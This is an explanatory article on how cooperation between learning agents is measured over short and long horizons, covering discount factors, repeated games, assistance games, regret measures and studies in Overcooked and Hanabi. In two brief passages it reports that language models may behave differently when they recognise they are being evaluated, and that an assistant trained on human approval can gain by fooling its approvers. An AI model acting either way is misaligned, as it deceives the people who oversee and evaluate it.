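# Measuring cooperation over short and long horizons in learning agents

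## Learning partners and the three meanings of "horizon"

A learning agent is a computer program, a robot or, in principle, a person whose behaviour changes with what it experiences during an interaction. Its partner is the human or other agent it interacts with. Researchers in machine learning and game theory study how well such pairs work together, usually by having them meet many times and adding up the results. This is difficult because the pair changes during the measurement. An agent that does poorly in its first ten meetings with a partner may do very well by the hundredth, while one that starts well may settle into a habit that harms both for as long as they stay together.

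The standard model divides the interaction into rounds. In each round, both parties choose an action, and each then receives a reward, a number representing how good the outcome was for that party. An agent's policy (game theorists mostly say "strategy") is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy can take the whole history of the interaction as input, so an agent can learn about its partner even if its program doesn't change between rounds. For example, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. In one case, it built the walls too tall. After the human broke a single block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other surplus blocks.

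### A kitchen assistant, after one shift and after thirty

Suppose a restaurant hires a kitchen assistant to work beside its cook. If she spends her first shift asking where everything goes, she slows them both down, and together they send out 50 plates that shift and 100 in every later one. If she guesses instead, and hunts for whatever she can't find, they send out 90 plates every shift. A manager who counts plates after one shift sees 50 against 90 and concludes that asking makes for a bad colleague. But the totals are equal after five shifts, at 450 plates each, and after thirty shifts they are 2,950 for asking and 2,700 for guessing.

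People use "the horizon" for three different lengths in this story. The *evaluation window* is the period over which an observer scores cooperation, here the manager's one shift or thirty. The *interaction length* is how many rounds the two parties will spend together. If the restaurant needs help for only one evening, asking wastes forty plates, even if everyone plans far ahead. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the assistant considers consequences when she decides whether to ask. If she thinks only of tonight, she will guess rather than ask, even with a thirty-shift contract.

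The confusion comes from the research literature. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) introduces the horizon as the number of stages for which a course of action will run, then treats it as the number of stages over which someone evaluates the agent. The two numbers are the same for a single planner with a well-defined task, so treating them as one causes no problems there. They differ when a developer tests an assistant for an hour and a customer then works with it for a year. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) does separate two of the lengths. The evaluation horizon is part of the definition of good performance, and nobody may change it to suit the agent. The planning horizon is a setting of the agent's planner.

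### The discount factor

Designers usually set the planning horizon through a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each later round counts less than the one before it. The agent then tries to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward in the first round, r₂ in the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9 the hundredth round carries about 0.00003 of the weight of the first; with γ = 0.99 it still carries 0.37. A common rule of thumb, which Jiang and colleagues also use, puts the planning horizon at 1/(1−γ) rounds, so 10 rounds for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

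In the kitchen, asking means 40 fewer plates tonight and 10 more in each later shift. An assistant who plans with γ = 0.5 values all those later plates at about 10 and does not ask. With γ = 0.9, she values them at about 86 and asks. Her decision changes at roughly γ = 0.8, where 1/(1−γ) equals five shifts, which is also when the two totals were equal.

The same formula also has another meaning, which is probably why planning horizon and interaction length are so easy to confuse. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), language models play matches that continue after each round with probability δ, so the expected length of a match is 1/(1−δ) rounds. An agent that values every round equally but knows the match may end computes the same weighted sum of rewards as an agent in an endless game that discounts rewards by a factor of δ per round. However, the continuation probability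 is a property of the match, and the agent's designer chooses the discount factor, so either can change without the other.

An agent with little experience can do better by planning less far ahead than the evaluation window reaches. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 small random decision problems, gave a planner limited experience of each, and scored the resulting policies with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. When experience was scarce, the planner often did better with a γ below 0.99, and the best γ rose as experience grew. They attribute this to overfitting. A far-sighted planner chooses among more policies, and with a poor model of the world it tends to pick one that suits the model's errors. An agent that has only just met its partner is in a similar position. However, the experience in these trials came from random actions, so a far-sighted planner could not choose actions in order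 to learn from them.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) covers that missing case. It compares a planner that counts only reward with an agent that also values information. Two of its three test problems required several observations before the right answer became clear. On those two, the agents behaved identically at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 the information-seeking agent succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on one problem and 22 on the other. So although a short planning horizon can protect an agent from its own bad model, it can also eliminate the value of information (the expected gain from acting after learning something rather than before). Neither experiment included a partner, and it is unclear how far the numbers apply to cooperation.

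### Shared goals and mixed motives

What the agent needs to learn depends on the game. In a *common-payoff game*, all players receive the same reward. Suppose the cook and the assistant each decide, without talking, whether the knives belong on the rack or in the drawer. Each cell below gives the agent's reward first and the partner's second.

| | Partner: rack | Partner: drawer |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent: rack** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
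| **Agent: drawer** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players in this coordination game can fail even though none of them gains by tricking another. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, point out that playing its half of a perfect joint plan does not help an agent when there are several incompatible perfect plans and the agent cannot know which one its partner has picked.

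In a *mixed-motive game* the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Partner: cooperate | Partner: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the partner does, the agent earns more in that round by defecting: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The partner faces the same payoffs, so if both defect for this reason, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have earned by both cooperating. Testers pay less attention to mixed-motive games like this one than one might expect. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), an account of a contest for language-model agents, argues that benchmarks typically use either fixed partners or fully competitive games and leave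 out the cases in between.

### Fixed and adaptive partners

A *best response* is the behaviour that earns the most reward against a given partner. It is easy to find if the partner is fixed, meaning that its choices do not depend on anything the agent has done. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the obvious method of playing a hundred or a thousand times with different policies and keeping the one that earned the most.

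An *adaptive partner* responds to what the learning agent has done so far, so the agent's trials affect how the partner behaves later. The course illustrates this with two friends who are choosing between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert and want above all to go together. If one friend learns from experience, the other can insist on Stravinsky every time, so that the learner never sees choosing Bach turn out well and gives in.

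In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can benefit an agent only if its partner reacts to what the agent does. Against a fixed partner, the best response is to defect in every round, however many rounds there are, because nothing the agent does will change how the partner acts later.

*Grim trigger* is a simple partner strategy that cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects in every later round. Its rule never changes, so it does not learn in the everyday sense, but it is adaptive because its actions depend on the agent's. An agent that always defects against it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, while an agent that always cooperates gets 3 in every round.

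| Rounds played | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 14 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1,004 | 3,000 |

With discounting and no last round, steady cooperation beats steady defection once γ exceeds one half. A known last round complicates this, because defection in that round can't be punished later. Once both players expect defection in the last round, the threat of punishment no longer deters defection in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Yue and colleagues ended their matches at random partly to weaken this effect. In their tournament, which used slightly different payoffs, four of six language models failed to beat grim trigger's average score per round. The six included small models such as GPT-5-mini, so the result is a poor guide to how the strongest current systems behave.

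Grim trigger is also the hardest partner to learn with by trial and error, because an agent that defects even once to explore loses its partner's cooperation permanently, whatever it learns later. Loftin and Oliehoek grant that such unforgiving behaviour may seem unrealistic between parties who want to cooperate, but they reasonably add that an agent might well retreat to a mediocre "safety" strategy when its partner at first fails to behave as expected.

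How far ahead an agent looks can matter even when the game and the partner stay the same. *SODE* (2026) tested the effect of reminding language-model agents, in effect, that the best move for one round may not give the best total for the whole game. With the reminder, cooperation with a generous partner stayed high across the rounds, compared with the baseline. Cooperation with an extortionate partner collapsed quickly with or without the reminder. The reminder probably lengthened the agents' planning horizon, though it may also have worked as a plain hint to cooperate. The collapse against extortion is some evidence against the hint reading, since a mere hint should have raised cooperation there too.

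### The assistance game

In the games above, both players can read the payoff table. A system that helps a person usually cannot, because it doesn't know what she wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this situation as a common-payoff game in which the human knows the goal and the assistant must infer it. The game shares the paper's title, but later work mostly calls it an *assistance game*.

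The game begins with a random draw of a starting state of the world and a goal, which enters the reward function as a parameter θ. The human sees θ and the assistant does not, but both know how likely each goal was before the draw. In every round, both players see the current state, choose an action and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Each sees what the other did, and the state then changes for the next round. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief, meaning the probabilities it currently assigns to the possible goals, so the assistant doesn't need to remember the rest of the history.

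In an assistance game, the human and the robot share one reward. If the owner drinks coffee in the morning, the robot does well exactly when she gets her coffee, but it does not want coffee for itself. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without any designer having to write "teach" or "ask questions" into the rules. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, stressed that people who know a robot is watching them will act differently in order to be more informative. Laidlaw and colleagues add that an assistant trained on human approval can gain by fooling the people who approve, whereas in an assistance game its reward depends on the true goal. All this holds within the model, which assumes that the assistant pursues its user's reward, and a real system may not do so.

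Versions of the game differ in the order of moves and in whether the human's preference, θ, can change. In the 2016 definition both players move at once. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) they take turns, and the robot updates its belief after each human action before moving. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) also let the human go first, but they allow θ to change from round to round, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues held it constant. What the robot learns about a fixed preference in round one is useful in every later round, but what it learns about a changing one becomes outdated. The robot still keeps its ability to interpret the human's actions, a sort of common language that the pair has to build through practice.

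### Regret and the choice of a window

An observer needs a benchmark to judge that a pair did badly. *Regret* is the gap between what the pair earned and what a stated benchmark would have earned. Suppose the benchmark is a kitchen assistant who knew every shelf from the start and whose team sent out 100 plates a shift. If the actual assistant asks, regret is 50 plates after one shift and still 50 after thirty. If the assistant guesses, regret is 10 plates after one shift and 300 after thirty. Regret that stops growing is a sign of successful learning, but an observer cannot detect it in a short window. Benchmarks also differ, most importantly in whether they account for how the partner would have reacted to different behaviour.

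A one-round window measures only the losses from learning, but an infinitely long window ignores them. Loftin and Oliehoek score an agent by its average payoff over an infinitely long run, which is sensible for asking what learning can eventually achieve. Losing 50 plates in the first shift doesn't affect that average, nor would losing 50,000 or any other finite number.

Formal definitions of cooperation also require someone to choose the horizon. *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) compares an agent's effect on the outcome with what a self-interested actor would have brought about in a similar circumstance, "within a specified time and space horizon".

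In the kitchen example, it was easy to compute which evaluation window gives a correct judgement about cooperation, and how much present performance an agent should give up for later cooperation, because the length of the contract, the loss from asking and the benefit of knowing were all given. A real learning agent usually has to estimate all three during the interaction, and its partner may be changing in response.

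## Measures of cooperation and the window each one needs

Researchers have measured cooperation by how often an agent picks the cooperative move, how much better off it leaves others than a selfish agent would have, how much teammates use each other's work, and how well a pair scores before and while it adapts. These measures can give different results for the same pair, and the choice of measure often determines the evaluation window.

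### The cooperation rate

The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which an agent cooperates. An agent that cooperates in 14 rounds out of 20 has a rate of 70%. Computing it requires only a record of the moves, not a model of the partner or the best possible score, which is probably why it is so common in work on the prisoner's dilemma.

The cooperation rate does not depend on the order of an agent's moves. Suppose one agent cooperates for ten rounds and then defects for ten, while another defects for ten and then cooperates for ten. Both score 50% over the twenty rounds. Over the first ten rounds alone, the first agent scores 100% and the second 0%, and over the last ten these scores are reversed. If the partner plays grim trigger, the two agents also earn very different totals under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier.

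| Agent's behaviour | Cooperation rate | Agent's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates for ten rounds, then defects | 50% | 44 | 39 |
| Defects for ten rounds, then cooperates | 50% | 14 | 59 |

The early cooperator gets 3 points a round for ten rounds, 5 when it first defects, and 1 a round after that. The late cooperator loses its partner's cooperation at once, so each of its ten cooperative moves only gives the partner 5 points.

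An observer of a learning agent mostly wants to know the order of its moves. An agent that cooperates early and then defects may have learned that defection scores higher, or it may have expected the game to end soon. If the cooperation comes late instead, the agent may have learned to cooperate, but too late for this partner. Splitting the record into blocks and reporting a cooperation rate for each recovers the trend, but the rates are noisier because one changed move in a block of ten rounds shifts the rate by ten percentage points.

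Anyone who scores a pair must also decide what to do with rounds in which only one player cooperates. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) gives them half credit. It computes how much a strategy cooperates with a copy of itself by adding the long-run share of rounds in which both cooperate to half the share in which only one does. Other researchers count only mutual cooperation. All three of the following pairs score 50% with half credit:

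| Pattern | With half credit | Mutual cooperation only | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in half the rounds and both defect in the rest | 50% | 50% | 2 and 2 |
| The players take turns defecting on each other | 50% | 0% | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| One always cooperates and the other always defects | 50% | 0% | 0 and 5 |

Giving half credit to rounds in which only one agent cooperates does little harm when a strategy plays its own copy, because neither copy is likely to be exploited permanently. When two different agents play, half credit can hide exploitation completely. Counting only mutual cooperation reveals the exploitation, but it also gives zero to the pair that takes turns defecting, even though both of its members do better than those in the pair that scores 50%.

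Even a carefully chosen rate reflects both how far ahead an agent plans and how much weight it gives to its partner's payoff, without separating them. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) separates the two in simulation by giving the partner's payoff an explicit weight, λ. The lowest tested λ at which both players cooperated in at least 80% of rounds was 0.50 at every planning horizon tested. At lower weights, longer planning could raise or lower cooperation. In one set of 100-round runs, it often reduced mutual cooperation, but when the temptation to defect was weak and λ was 0.3, mutual cooperation rose slightly, from 17% for agents that considered only the present move to 20% for agents with a planning horizon of four.

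Planning could greatly increase cooperation when the agent's model of its partner predicted strong reciprocity, and modestly reduce it when the model predicted little. So if a developer lengthens an agent's planning horizon and it cooperates more, the agent may still give its partner's welfare no more weight than before, and it may defect as soon as it meets a partner who doesn't reciprocate.

The first round should have its own cooperation rate, because an agent can't yet be responding to anything its partner has done. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments between copies of the same language model. They recorded an overall cooperation rate and a first-round rate, which they call one-shot cooperation, when the prompt withheld the opponent's identity. The prompt called the two moves "action a" and "action b" so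 that the models could not react to the word "cooperate".

Each tournament had six players. In the first version, everyone played for themselves. In the second, two teams of three played only against each other. In the third, teammates also played each other. For two of the three small models tested, Qwen3 and Phi4, both cooperation rates were highest in the third version. The other model, Cogito, was more cooperative overall, especially when it met only rivals. Tonini and Galke suspect that it understood the game less well.

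Their first-round figure is a little hard to interpret. One-shot cooperation normally means cooperating with no prospect of meeting again, but these matches could continue after the first round, so a model might have cooperated to benefit in later rounds. Players could also leave after any round, so the length of a match depends on how it is going. The overall cooperation rate then depends on the method of averaging. Suppose an agent cooperates in every round of a twenty-round match and defects in four other matches that each end after one round. Pooling all the rounds gives a cooperation rate of 83%, while averaging over the five matches gives 20%.

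A given cooperation rate also means less in a game where cooperating is easy. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures the game rather than the players, by estimating what share of their rewards the players would have to exchange before individual and group interests lined up. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, that share is 40%. If each player gave slightly more than that to the other, each would earn more by cooperating, whatever the other did. If the reward for defecting on a cooperator were 4 instead of 5, the threshold would drop to 25%, and an 80% cooperation rate would be weaker evidence of a cooperative agent than the same rate in the original game.

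The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* raises a more basic objection to counting moves in test games. It argues that researchers cannot draw conclusions about behaviour in real settings unless they understand what caused the cooperation in an experiment. It also points to evidence that language models behave differently when they recognise that they are being evaluated. It proposes testing separately the capabilities and propensities that make up cooperative behaviour. The objection seems strongest for short windows, since a long record at least shows how an agent reacts when its partner changes course. But if the agent knows it is in a test, a long record has the same problem as a short one.

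### The counterfactual measure

A cooperation rate requires moves already labelled "cooperate" or "defect", and in most environments moves can't be labelled that way. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) introduced sequential social dilemmas, in which agents cooperate more or less through a whole course of action, so a single step to the left is neither cooperation nor defection.

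Barnett and colleagues complain that researchers often fall back on an "I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" approach. Their measure compares what an agent brought about with what a self-interested actor would have brought about in its place. To work out what that actor would have done, they reduce the game to a Markov decision process, a problem with a single decision-maker whose actions change the state of the world and bring rewards. This is usually done by treating the other agents' behaviour as part of the environment. An ordinary planning algorithm can then find the selfish course of action that earns the most reward. They applied the measure to a varied pool of behaviours in mixed-motive dilemmas and predator-prey environments.

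An observer measuring cooperation has to choose how much time and space to cover. Suppose an agent shares a pond with a neighbour, and can either take 2 units of fish today or leave them to grow into 3 units that the two will share equally tomorrow. A selfish agent takes the fish, since 2 is more than 1.5. A simple way to score restraint is to count how much more the neighbour gets than under the selfish choice, which is nothing in a one-day window and 1.5 units in a two-day window. The spatial limit can matter as much. If the agent spares the pond but empties the stream that feeds it, an observer who looks only at the pond will record restraint.

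A longer window captures delayed benefits, but it can also change what the selfish actor would do. If the fish grow into 5 units instead of 3, the agent's half is 2.5 units, so over two days even a selfish agent would wait. Restraint then earns no credit, although the neighbour receives 2.5 units. Over one day it also earns no credit, because nothing has arrived yet. The agent gets credit only if the observer counts two days of results but compares them with a selfish actor who plans for one day. Anyone who uses a counterfactual measure should therefore state both the evaluation window and the selfish actor's planning horizon.

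If an agent's credit for cooperating is its partner's earnings minus what the partner would have earned with a selfish agent, then in a repeated game the credit can depend heavily on the partner's strategy. Suppose an agent cooperates in all 1,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. If its partner also cooperates unconditionally, the partner earns 3,000 points. A selfish agent would have defected throughout and left it with nothing, so the credit is 3,000 points. If the partner plays grim trigger, it still earns 3,000 points, but a selfish agent that planned for the whole game would have defected only in the last round. That would have left the partner with 2,997 points, so the credit for the same moves is only 3 points.

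Whether that is a mistake depends on what the observer wants to know. It is right to give almost no credit for cooperation that a selfish agent would also have chosen when testing whether the agent would keep cooperating once it stopped being profitable. But 3 points out of 3,000 is far too little as a measure of how well the pair works together.

The comparison also ignores what the agent was trying to do. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* that people judge whether someone helped by considering both the person's intention and the difference the action made. Their computational model infers the intention by working back from the action to a goal that would explain it, and simulates what would otherwise have happened. They find that the simulation is critical for judging whether someone actually helped, which supports the counterfactual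 approach, but their model also needs the intention.

Intention is especially important for an agent that is still learning. If we compare results over a single shift, a kitchen assistant who asks questions counts as a hindrance, even though she is trying to help and will soon succeed. Comparing results over thirty shifts corrects this, but that evidence isn't available on her first evening.

When the partner learns, the observer cannot just replay its recorded moves next to a selfish agent, because the partner would have learned different habits from that agent. The simulation has to include the partner's learning rule, which a researcher can know when the partner is a program but hardly ever when the partner is a person.

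### Constructive interdependence

The comparison with a selfish actor is of little use in a common-payoff game, where selfish and cooperative agents maximize the same reward. Researchers studying these games mostly report the shared reward instead. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, object that a team can earn a high reward while one member does all the work. A person may well compensate for an idle or unresponsive machine, and the machine's failure will then not show in the reward.

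The experiments use Overcooked, a benchmark based on a video game in which two cooks prepare soups in a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup, and both receive the reward. In one kitchen layout, each cook can reach only some of what a soup requires, so they must cooperate. In the other, either cook could make a soup alone, but they can save time by passing onions across a counter.

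To count cooperation, Biswas and colleagues translate the game into STRIPS, a planning notation that describes each action by what must be true before it (its preconditions) and what it makes true or false. For example, putting an onion on the counter makes "onion on counter" true, which is a precondition for picking it up. An *interdependence* is a pair of actions by different players in which the first produces a precondition of the second. The player who acts first is the giver, and the other is the receiver.

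An interdependence is *constructive* if it meets two further conditions. First, the object that changes hands must end up as part of the completed goal, as an onion does in a soup. Second, the giver must not later get the object back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. The second condition rules out two cooks passing one onion back and forth.

The experiment used four agents called COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. Their developers had trained them for shared reward with a varied population of partners, so that they could work with strangers. Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 people from their university, used five in a pilot and had a final sample of 31. The averages were:

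| Agent playing with a person | Reward, cooperation optional | Constructive interdependencies, cooperation optional | Reward, cooperation necessary | Constructive interdependencies, cooperation necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

The correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.81 where cooperation was necessary and only 0.19 where it was optional. The high figure isn't very surprising, since a team in that layout cannot deliver a soup without handing things over. The low one is more informative, because it means a good score in the optional layout is weak evidence of whether the two players relied on each other.

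People did try to involve the agents. In the optional layout, people started between 52% and 67% of the interdependencies, depending on the agent, but the agents ignored between 70% and 98% of people's attempts. Where cooperation was necessary, the agents ignored only about two in five. These figures may somewhat overstate the rejections in the optional layout. Putting an onion on the counter counts as an invitation because the other player could pick it up, but a person may put one down just to free her hands.

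A trial with a scripted partner gives stronger evidence. The partner always put onions on the counter for the other cook, which is the efficient plan in that kitchen. If both players had followed the plan, COLE's team would have reached about 4.4 constructive interdependencies, but it reached 0.6. HSP and FCP never took any of the onions the partner left for them, and their teams earned no reward.

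The measure can also give a misleading score. Two experienced cooks might sensibly split the work, with each making whole soups and keeping out of the other's way. They would score zero, although each has adapted to the other. Biswas and colleagues deliberately count only cases where one player's action enables the other's, not cases where people merely pool separate contributions. Whether a zero is misleading depends on whether splitting the work was the better plan, which can't be determined from the count.

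A developer could also train an agent on the count. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues gave three of the agents a bonus for constructive interdependencies during five million steps of training. The agents' interdependence scores rose steadily while their task reward stayed about the same. This is encouraging, but the extra handovers did not produce noticeably more soup. An agent trained this way could learn to hand things over because handovers earn points, so a high count would no longer be good evidence that it had adapted to its partner.

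The window for this measure must be long enough for objects to reach their final state. If someone places an onion on the counter just before time runs out, it adds nothing to the count, however good the plan. Counts also grow with playing time, so they are comparable only between windows of equal length. A single count for a whole session loses the order of events, as a cooperation rate does. For example, a person might offer onions ten times in the first minutes, see the agent ignore them all, and work alone from then on. In a later window she makes no offers, so an observer who tracked only the share of ignored offers would miss that cooperation had ended.

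### Zero-shot performance and adaptation regret

The Overcooked agents came from research that aims for good results with a stranger straight away. *Zero-shot performance* is the score an agent reaches with a new partner before adapting to that partner. It is the right measure when the interaction will end before anyone can learn much, as when two drivers meet at a junction. For longer relationships it can favour the wrong agent, because it doesn't measure how fast the agent improves.

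Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, proposed adaptation regret to fill the gap. It adds up, while an agent adapts to a new partner, how far each score falls short of the best-response score for that partner. In symbols, after T games or blocks of games,

adaptation regret = T × C* − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T)

where C* is the best-response score and C₁, C₂ and so on are the scores the agent actually reached, averaged over repeated trials. The sum includes the very first score, so a poor start counts, and so does every later shortfall.

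In a hypothetical example, the best response to two agents' partner scores 22 per block. Agent A scores 15 in every block. Agent B scores 5, 9, 13, 17 and 20 in the first five blocks, then stays at 20.

| Blocks played | A's latest score | B's latest score | A's adaptation regret | B's adaptation regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 7 | 17 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 46 |
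| 7 | 15 | 20 | 49 | 50 |
| 8 | 15 | 20 | 56 | 52 |
| 10 | 15 | 20 | 70 | 56 |

A is far ahead on zero-shot performance. B is the better partner from the fourth block on, but does not make up for its slow start until the eighth. Adaptation regret is therefore lower for A after five blocks (35 against 46) and lower for B after ten (56 against 70), so an observer who uses this measure still has to choose a window. If the pair will stay together for five blocks, A is the better choice despite B's steep improvement.

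#### The Hanabi experiments

Nekoei and colleagues tested the idea on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players exchange a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. Good players also use conventions that give hints extra meaning. A hint about a card's colour might mean "play this now" to one pair and "keep this" to another, so two excellent players with different conventions can score very badly together.

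The researchers collected agents trained by several methods and chose partners that could each score well with some other agent. They also varied how different the partners in a group were. To measure this diversity, they divided the partners' average score with each other by 25 and subtracted the result from 1. Diversity is near 0 when the partners all play well together and near 1 when they all fail together. Five learners each adapted to five partners, whose policies stayed fixed.

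In most cases a simple method, independent Q-learning, adapted about as quickly as off-belief learning, the leading zero-shot method in the comparison. In independent Q-learning, an agent treats its partner as part of the environment and learns from experience how much reward each action tends to bring. Off-belief learning trains an agent as though earlier moves had come from a fixed random player, which keeps the agent from developing private conventions.

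With the most diverse partners, the ranking of these two learners reversed, much as it did for the invented agents. Both started with the same zero-shot performance. After 20,000 steps of adaptation the simple learner was ahead, and after 200,000 the off-belief learner had overtaken it.

During adaptation, all five learners used independent Q-learning, whatever method had trained them before, so the comparison is less about learning rules than their names suggest. They differed in the starting points and settings that their earlier training gave them. The result therefore suggests that starting without private conventions does not by itself make an agent quick to learn another agent's conventions. The settings also mattered. For example, learners adapted faster, up to a point, when they updated their policies more often for the same amount of play.

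All of them adapted extremely slowly, taking millions of games to adjust to a partner from a different training method. At twenty minutes a game, one million games would take a human partner 38 years of nonstop play. Even with careful tuning, no method adapted well in fewer than thousands of games. In any realistic partnership with a person, an observer would therefore have seen little more than the agents' zero-shot performance, and a curve that bends upwards after 200,000 steps would have made no practical difference.

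#### What the benchmark hides

In their main results, Nekoei and colleagues used the game's maximum of 25 as C* rather than each partner's best-response score. This choice doesn't affect which of two agents has lower regret with the same partner, because both are compared with the same number. In the invented example, a benchmark of 25 would give A a regret of 50 after five blocks and B a regret of 61, still a difference of 11.

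The choice of benchmark affects what total regret means. If the best possible score with a partner is 22 and the benchmark is 25, even a perfect learner adds 3 points of regret in every block. Its total regret never levels off, so an observer who waits for that will wrongly conclude that it never finished learning. A partner who is hard for everyone to play with can also dominate an agent's average regret.

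Nekoei and colleagues acknowledge that the sum can also mislead because a very high or very low starting score may dominate it, making the total a poor measure of the speed of adaptation. They therefore also report the scores at several moments, as the table above does. Reporting the scores seems the better practice in general, since readers can compute the regret for any window from the full list of scores but can't recover the scores from one regret figure.

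A score also doesn't capture everything that matters to a human partner. Nekoei and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people scored equally well at Hanabi with an agent that followed hand-written rules and with one trained for zero-shot play. They strongly preferred the rule-following agent and complained of a lack of mutual understanding and trust with the other. This preference has no effect on regret in a fixed series of games, but it may determine how long the interaction lasts when people can choose whether to continue.

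The most serious limitation is that the partners stayed fixed. Nekoei and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when the goal is to adapt within a few games, and they leave partners that learn to future work. But their agents needed thousands or millions of games to adapt, and a human partner would have changed over that many.

An adaptive partner also undermines the benchmark. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round, so C* is 3 for a long match. An agent that defects in the first round can get at most 1 point a round from then on. If it then defects every round, it is playing as well as it can, but its adaptation regret still grows by 2 points a round and reaches 16 after ten rounds. If the observer instead resets the benchmark to what is still possible, regret stops growing but no longer reflects what the agent lost by defecting in the first round. *Policy regret*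 deals with this by comparing the agent with the best fixed strategy, taking into account how the partner would have reacted to that strategy. *Assistance regret* compares a human and an assistant with the best they could have done together.

#### Adapting to unseen partners since 2025

More recent work tries to avoid slow retraining. Jing, Li and colleagues note in *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, a 2026 conference paper, that retraining an agent on the few samples available from a new partner typically ruins its existing abilities. Their Overcooked agent leaves its language models unchanged and collects examples of play in their prompts. One model uses these examples to predict the partner's next action, and another uses them to predict how the kitchen will change and what reward will follow. The agent simulates several possible continuations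 for each action it could take, then chooses the action with the highest estimated value.

The language models were small, under 10 billion parameters. Jing and colleagues report that with unfamiliar partners, including programs that imitate human players, their agent generally did better than both other language-model agents and agents trained on large populations of partners. It also did better with more computing time for its simulations. Predicting from examples in a prompt therefore looks like a promising way to adapt within a single session, whereas the Hanabi learners needed thousands of games.

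It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from adaptation. Jing and colleagues define success as the expected total reward with partners drawn from a test population. An agent that begins well because its language models already contain a lot of knowledge about kitchens can score as well as one that begins badly and learns quickly. To separate the two, we would need to score each successive stretch of play with the same partner, as in the Hanabi experiments.

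The simulations are also weak at judging cooperation over longer stretches, because the agent's own moves after the first action are random. Leaving an onion on the counter still looks good if the partner will pick it up. But a first move that helps only if the agent itself follows through several steps later may look worthless, even when the partner's behavior is predicted perfectly.

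## What can be guaranteed in the long run when the partner also learns

The Hanabi learners needed thousands of games to adjust to partners that never changed. When the partner learns too, even unlimited play may not show an agent how well a strategy would work, because the partner's response depends on how long the agent has used that strategy and on what the agent did before. Any guarantee of eventual cooperation therefore depends on which partners the agent may meet and on the benchmark that defines success.

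### External and adaptive regret

*External regret* compares an agent's earnings with what it would have earned by playing a single action throughout, if every move of the partner had stayed the same. *Adaptive regret*, as Loftin and Oliehoek define it, lets the partner react:

adaptive regret = max V(e, φ) − V(π, φ)

Here π is the agent's strategy, φ is the partner's, and V is the agent's average payoff per round over an infinitely long run. The maximum is over a list of candidate strategies e, each of which the agent could have followed from the first round. Despite the similar name, this quantity differs from the adaptation regret in the Hanabi experiments.

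The two benchmarks can rank the same agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents each play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against grim trigger, with the payoffs used earlier.

| Agent's behaviour | Agent's total | Best fixed action, partner's moves unchanged | Best fixed action, partner reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| Always defects | 104 | 104 | 300 |

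The cooperator has an external regret of 200 points, because defecting against the partner's 100 recorded acts of cooperation would have earned 500 points instead of 300. The defector has no external regret, although it earned about a third as much as the cooperator. When regret also accounts for how the partner would have reacted, the cooperator has none and the defector has 196 points, or about 2 points a round.

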